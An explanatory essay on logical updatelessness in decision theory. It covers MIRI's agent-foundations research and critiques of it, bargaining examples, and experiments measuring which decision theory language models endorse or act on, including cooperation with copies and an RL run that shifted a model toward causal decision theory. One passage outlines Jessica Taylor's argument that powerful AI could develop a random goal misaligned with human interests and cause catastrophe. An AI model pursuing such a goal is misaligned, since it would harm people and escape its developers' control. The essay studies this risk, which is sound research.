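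In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained the scepticism about "highly reliable agent design". This was MIRI's attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, and it included decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Dewey agreed that existing theories such as causal decision theory are unsatisfactory. But he gave the research only about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, even if it matured and little other alignment research took place. Taking other research into account, he lowered the estimate to about 10 percent.

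Dewey had found no case where anyone used a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real AI system. The axioms might also describe the wrong things, since one could perhaps describe a neural network as an approximation to ideal reasoning and still learn nothing about how it works or fails. Dewey also thought a promising approach would have won over more AI researchers. This kind of evidence can mislead, because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory either, though Dewey was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy.

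The fall from 20 to 10 percent reflects an alternative that Dewey drew largely from Christiano: training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could learn the rules of thumb and sanity checks that let people cope without knowing which decision theory is correct. Christiano argued that it would not have to imitate human judgement perfectly, because even a vague idea of what people want would lead it to ask them before acting, and their answers could correct its remaining mistakes. On this view, nobody has to settle in advance whether an AI should pay Omega.

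Asking for advice works well for questions that can wait. It helps less with deciding whether to commit before learning more, since asking is itself a way of learning more. Human rules of thumb also give little guidance on when to stop.

### MIRI's reasons

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016), MIRI's executive director, agreed with the reviewers that advanced AI will almost certainly not be based on logic, and said that MIRI had no plan to build practical systems out of theorem provers. MIRI used logic because mathematics already has tools for stating claims such as "this program outputs 7". It aimed to understand how a reasoner with limited deductive ability should work, so that people could later design systems whose reasoning they understood.

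One reviewer objected that real agents will rely on heuristics, so foundational problems in logic probably won't affect them. Soares replied that heuristics approximating something that wouldn't work probably won't work well either. The reply has some force for logical updatelessness. A language model has no explicit prior over digits of pi, but it learns by reasoning, and its preferences may change over a long calculation. Such a change isn't necessarily harmful, though. Soares accepted that people mostly manage to trust themselves without having solved the paradoxes of self-reference, and trained systems may cope with computed facts in a similarly imperfect way.

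According to Soares, the main disagreement was that MIRI expected alignment to be very hard without a principled understanding of how a system reasons, and thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first. MIRI also focused on finding a design that reliably pursues any goal at all partly because, according to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, this challenge offered more questions that researchers could work on immediately than its other two.

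Soares told Dewey that MIRI did not match each open problem to a particular disaster. Soares compared the mistakes MIRI feared to a choice that the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because of it. Similarly, a confused idea of good reasoning could cause many different faults in a later system, including some that researchers can already foresee. This is a reason to study foundations in general, but not a reason to favor logical updatelessness over other foundational problems.

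MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to a more explicit argument by Jessica Taylor, one of its researchers. Taylor distinguished the reasoning that a system's designers understand from the reasoning that goes on inside its components. For example, the designers of the Go program AlphaGo understood its search procedure and its training, but not whatever its neural network did to judge a move. In outline, the argument runs:

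1. The first AI systems powerful enough to settle the world's future will be good at choosing actions by their consequences.
2. If AI develops in the usual way, this ability will arise inside components that the designers don't understand.
3. It will come with a more or less random goal, which will not match human interests.
4. These systems will therefore cause a catastrophe.

MIRI hoped to prevent this by finding a simple core of good reasoning and getting people to build AI around it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor had prompted the account, doubted the first step most, because early powerful systems might plan well only within limited domains, as AlphaGo does. Taylor also conceded that nobody had a clean argument for looking for the core in decision theory and that the choice rested mostly on intuition.

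Soares added that he would have worried less if people had to understand good reasoning to build highly capable AI, but that they probably didn't. The success of language models in the 2020s supports this, but it also makes MIRI's remedy harder to apply, since developers can now build powerful systems without the theory.

The research could be useful in a more modest way. If researchers become less confused about how agents reason, they may be better at predicting and explaining what AI systems do, even without equations to build into those systems. An explanation of why logical updatelessness has no full solution would then be useful in itself. Developers could learn from it, for example, that an AI may have a reason to avoid learning something. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, still described the whole approach as one of the most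 controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

### MIRI moves on

MIRI's priorities shifted during these years. It added a research agenda on machine learning in May 2016. In November 2018 it announced new lines of research whose results it would keep private by default, alongside its public work on agent foundations. In late 2019 a MIRI researcher said they spent most of their technical time on this private work. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that this research had made only limited progress. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its agent foundations team left later that year. Demski continued the work on trust and open-minded updatelessness outside MIRI.

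MIRI made the last change because it had come to believe that alignment research of any kind was very unlikely to succeed in time. That belief is about how fast AI is advancing and counts against most other technical research too, so the change is not a verdict on logical updatelessness.

### How often the problem comes up

The commenter who proposed updating only on computations expected logical counterfactual muggings to be rare, and the standard example does require an unusual combination of circumstances. Omega must make its offer to an agent that cannot compute the digit at first but can later, has no chance to make a binding commitment in between, and has no reputation to protect.

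Soto agreed that we will almost certainly never meet Omega, but argued that situations with the same structure are normal when agents try to predict each other. Here a fact about the other agent's program takes the place of the digit. Suppose two AI agents have to divide $10 and get nothing if they disagree. One in five possible opponents demands $9 no matter what. The others lock themselves into demanding $9 if they expect the agent to give in to stubborn opponents, and otherwise settle for $5. The agent's two policies are then worth

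give in to stubborn opponents: $1

never give in: 0.2 × $0 + 0.8 × $5 = $4

Now the agent analyses its opponent's program and proves that this opponent would have demanded $9 regardless. Refusing costs the agent $1 and gains it nothing, much as paying Omega does once the agent has computed an 8. An agent that updates on the proof accepts the $1. But if opponents can foresee this, they will all be stubborn, and the agent will never get more than $1. The example also avoids Dai's objection about altered programs, because opponents need only forecast how the agent treats stubborn opponents, and nobody has to imagine false mathematics.

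The example shows that the structure isn't exotic, but it still makes the strong assumptions that the agents predict each other well and can't make an enforceable deal. Businesses that use AI agents have contracts, courts and repeat customers, all of which give an updating agent good reasons to turn down a bad offer. However, accurate prediction may become easier. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents that deal with one another already often run on models from the same family. Neither side has estimated how often all the conditions hold together.

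Even if such situations are common, agents should not necessarily be more updateless. Never giving in is the worse policy if more than 80 percent of opponents would be stubborn whatever the agent's policy, and two agents that both follow it may end up in the kind of conflict commitment races produce.

### What language models say

People can ask a large language model which decision theory it favours, although nobody programs one into it. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model tested would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, as UDT recommends. None of the models mentioned UDT or functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of a procedure that predictors and copies may also run. The author, who favours FDT, was tempted to conclude that intelligent systems converge on the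 right answer, but warned that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. A commenter noticed that some answers called the predictor "Omega" and used other LessWrong vocabulary, which suggests that the models had partly learned their answers from that forum.

A follow-up from early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, found that models one-box and also choose to smoke in the Smoking Lesion. Causal decision theory recommends smoking but not one-boxing, so the combination fits FDT better. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 experiment, asked two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to name their decision theory. Each named FDT 100 times out of 100.

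These answers can depend on the wording of the question. In another test, Fable took both boxes under the default prompt, but only one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. A model's answers about decision theory may therefore be at least partly deference to other people's opinions.

DTBench measures these attitudes more systematically. According to Epoch AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions, most written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case, and random guessing scores 40 percent on them. The other 130 ask for the model's own view.

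Models that answer the benchmark's reasoning questions more accurately tend to reject causal decision theory when asked what they would do. The benchmark paper reports a correlation of 0.97 among Anthropic's models, 0.55 among OpenAI's and 0.8 across all models. General ability still predicted a model's attitude after controlling for its skill at working out what a theory recommends in the same scenario, which suggests that better models aren't just more skilled at applying a preference that all models share. The paper doesn't establish the cause, but one suggestion is that Anthropic trains more on LessWrong and that other companies train on Claude's output.

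Developers have begun to treat the matter as relevant to safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a decision theory evaluation in its alignment assessment, next to tests for honesty and reckless behaviour.

But these results show very little about updatelessness. An evidential agent that updates on everything it learns will still one-box, so most of the benchmark cannot distinguish it from an updateless one. In the discussion under *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on an Anthropic model card, the benchmark's creators say that only a few questions separate the two, including some about counterfactual mugging, and that they were tentatively planning to add more. Cooper, who works on the benchmark, classified 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully side with evidential decision theory. An updateless agent would answer only two of them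 differently from an evidential agent that updates. Two questions are too few to show how the model treats observed facts, and none of these reports describes a question about a logical coin.

### How language models act

Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour instead of opinions. They had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. They sampled each decision ten times.

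When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score in the prompt, the models behaved very differently from one another:

| Models | Response to the similarity score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0 percent, and always cooperate from somewhere between 60 and 80 percent upwards |
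| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80 percent similarity, in 70 percent of samples, then drops back to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every score, cooperating slightly more as the score rises |

The models' written reasoning helps explain the differences. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason like a causal agent, treating the other player's choice as something it could not affect, even at 100 percent similarity. Other models read the similarity score, s, as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but they disagreed about what happens otherwise. Most often they assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect, while a few assumed that the other player would do the opposite of whatever they did. With payoffs of 3 each when both cooperate, 1 each when both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator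 when only one defects, the first assumption makes cooperating worth 3s and defecting worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 33 percent. Under the second assumption, cooperating is still worth 3s but defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better only when s is above 71 percent.

The models mostly justified cooperation by citing their own payoff, and rarely the total for both players. But their reasoning was not always careful. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and in further experiments Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described differences instead of similarities. Kundu and colleagues found that cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

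*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that knowing they are playing a copy of themselves helps some models in games that reward making the same choice. The knowledge can hurt in games where the players need to choose differently, because two copies with the same information tend to pick the same action. Part of this limit comes from the games themselves, since copies with nothing to tell them apart can take different roles only by chance.

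In both experiments, the models acted on a description of the other player, and neither experiment included a fact that a model could compute and then ignore. Cooperation with a copy, like one-boxing, is therefore not a sign of logical updatelessness.

A direct test would be fairly easy to build. An experimenter could present a language model with the mugging, using a digit of pi that the model can find only by running a program. To decide whether to award the prize, the experimenter would run the model again with a false result in place of the program's output and see whether it pays. This would avoid much of the trouble over how Omega alters an agent's mind, because the digit would enter the model's reasoning at one known place. Some would remain, because a model that reads a digit from a program's output has arguably observed the digit, not computed it. The model would also have to lose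 something real by paying, or the test would measure only what the model says.

### What training and competition might favour

Pressure from training or from other agents might make later models updateless, even if current ones are not. Soto considered this possibility in 2024 and found arguments for and against it.

Updatelessness resembles a large bet on one's prior. An agent that commits to being aggressive gains a lot if the others are timid and suffers badly if they aren't. Gamblers who stake everything on favourable bets tend to go broke. If a bet triples the stake 60 percent of the time and loses it otherwise, someone who stakes everything multiplies their money by 1.8 on average each round, but has only a 0.6 percent chance of having anything left after ten rounds. An agent that adapts to whatever it learns avoids such disasters, so agents of this kind might outlast the bolder ones.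 But others can exploit an agent that always adapts, so it might also lose most of its resources.

Soto did not know which effect would be stronger, and the answer could differ between training a single AI, competition on Earth and contact between distant civilisations. A system's decision theory might also depend on accidents of its history, or on how habits useful in training extend to new situations. If so, developers may be able to influence it. Soto suggested that people who saw a young AI about to make a naive commitment could, before it did, teach it facts that are safe to know, such as ways of bargaining that leave no party worse off.

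The experiment on Kimi K2.6 shows one way training can shape these attitudes. The researchers gave the model 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Two cooperators got 1 point each, two defectors got 0, and a lone defector got 2 while the other player lost 1. For each prompt they sampled 16 responses, graded every response by its average score against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average.

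Suppose half the responses cooperate. A cooperator then faces seven other cooperators and eight defectors, and a defector faces eight cooperators and seven other defectors. Their average scores are

cooperate: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 = −0.07

defect: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 1.07

Training therefore strengthens defection, even though a model that always cooperated with itself would earn 1 point per game and one that always defected would earn 0.

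After 70 steps of training, the effect had spread from the model's choices to its opinions. The model was 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, it changed 24 answers from evidential to causal and two from causal to evidential. Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, it said yes in 0 of 20 samples before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

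The researchers chose this set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and think it very unlikely that companies train their models in games so similar to this one. They don't know how large the effect would be in ordinary training with several agents, or how easily further training could reverse it. The direction of the effect also depends on the grading method. If each response had played against an exact duplicate of itself, cooperators would have scored 1 and defectors 0, and training on the same game would have strengthened cooperation.
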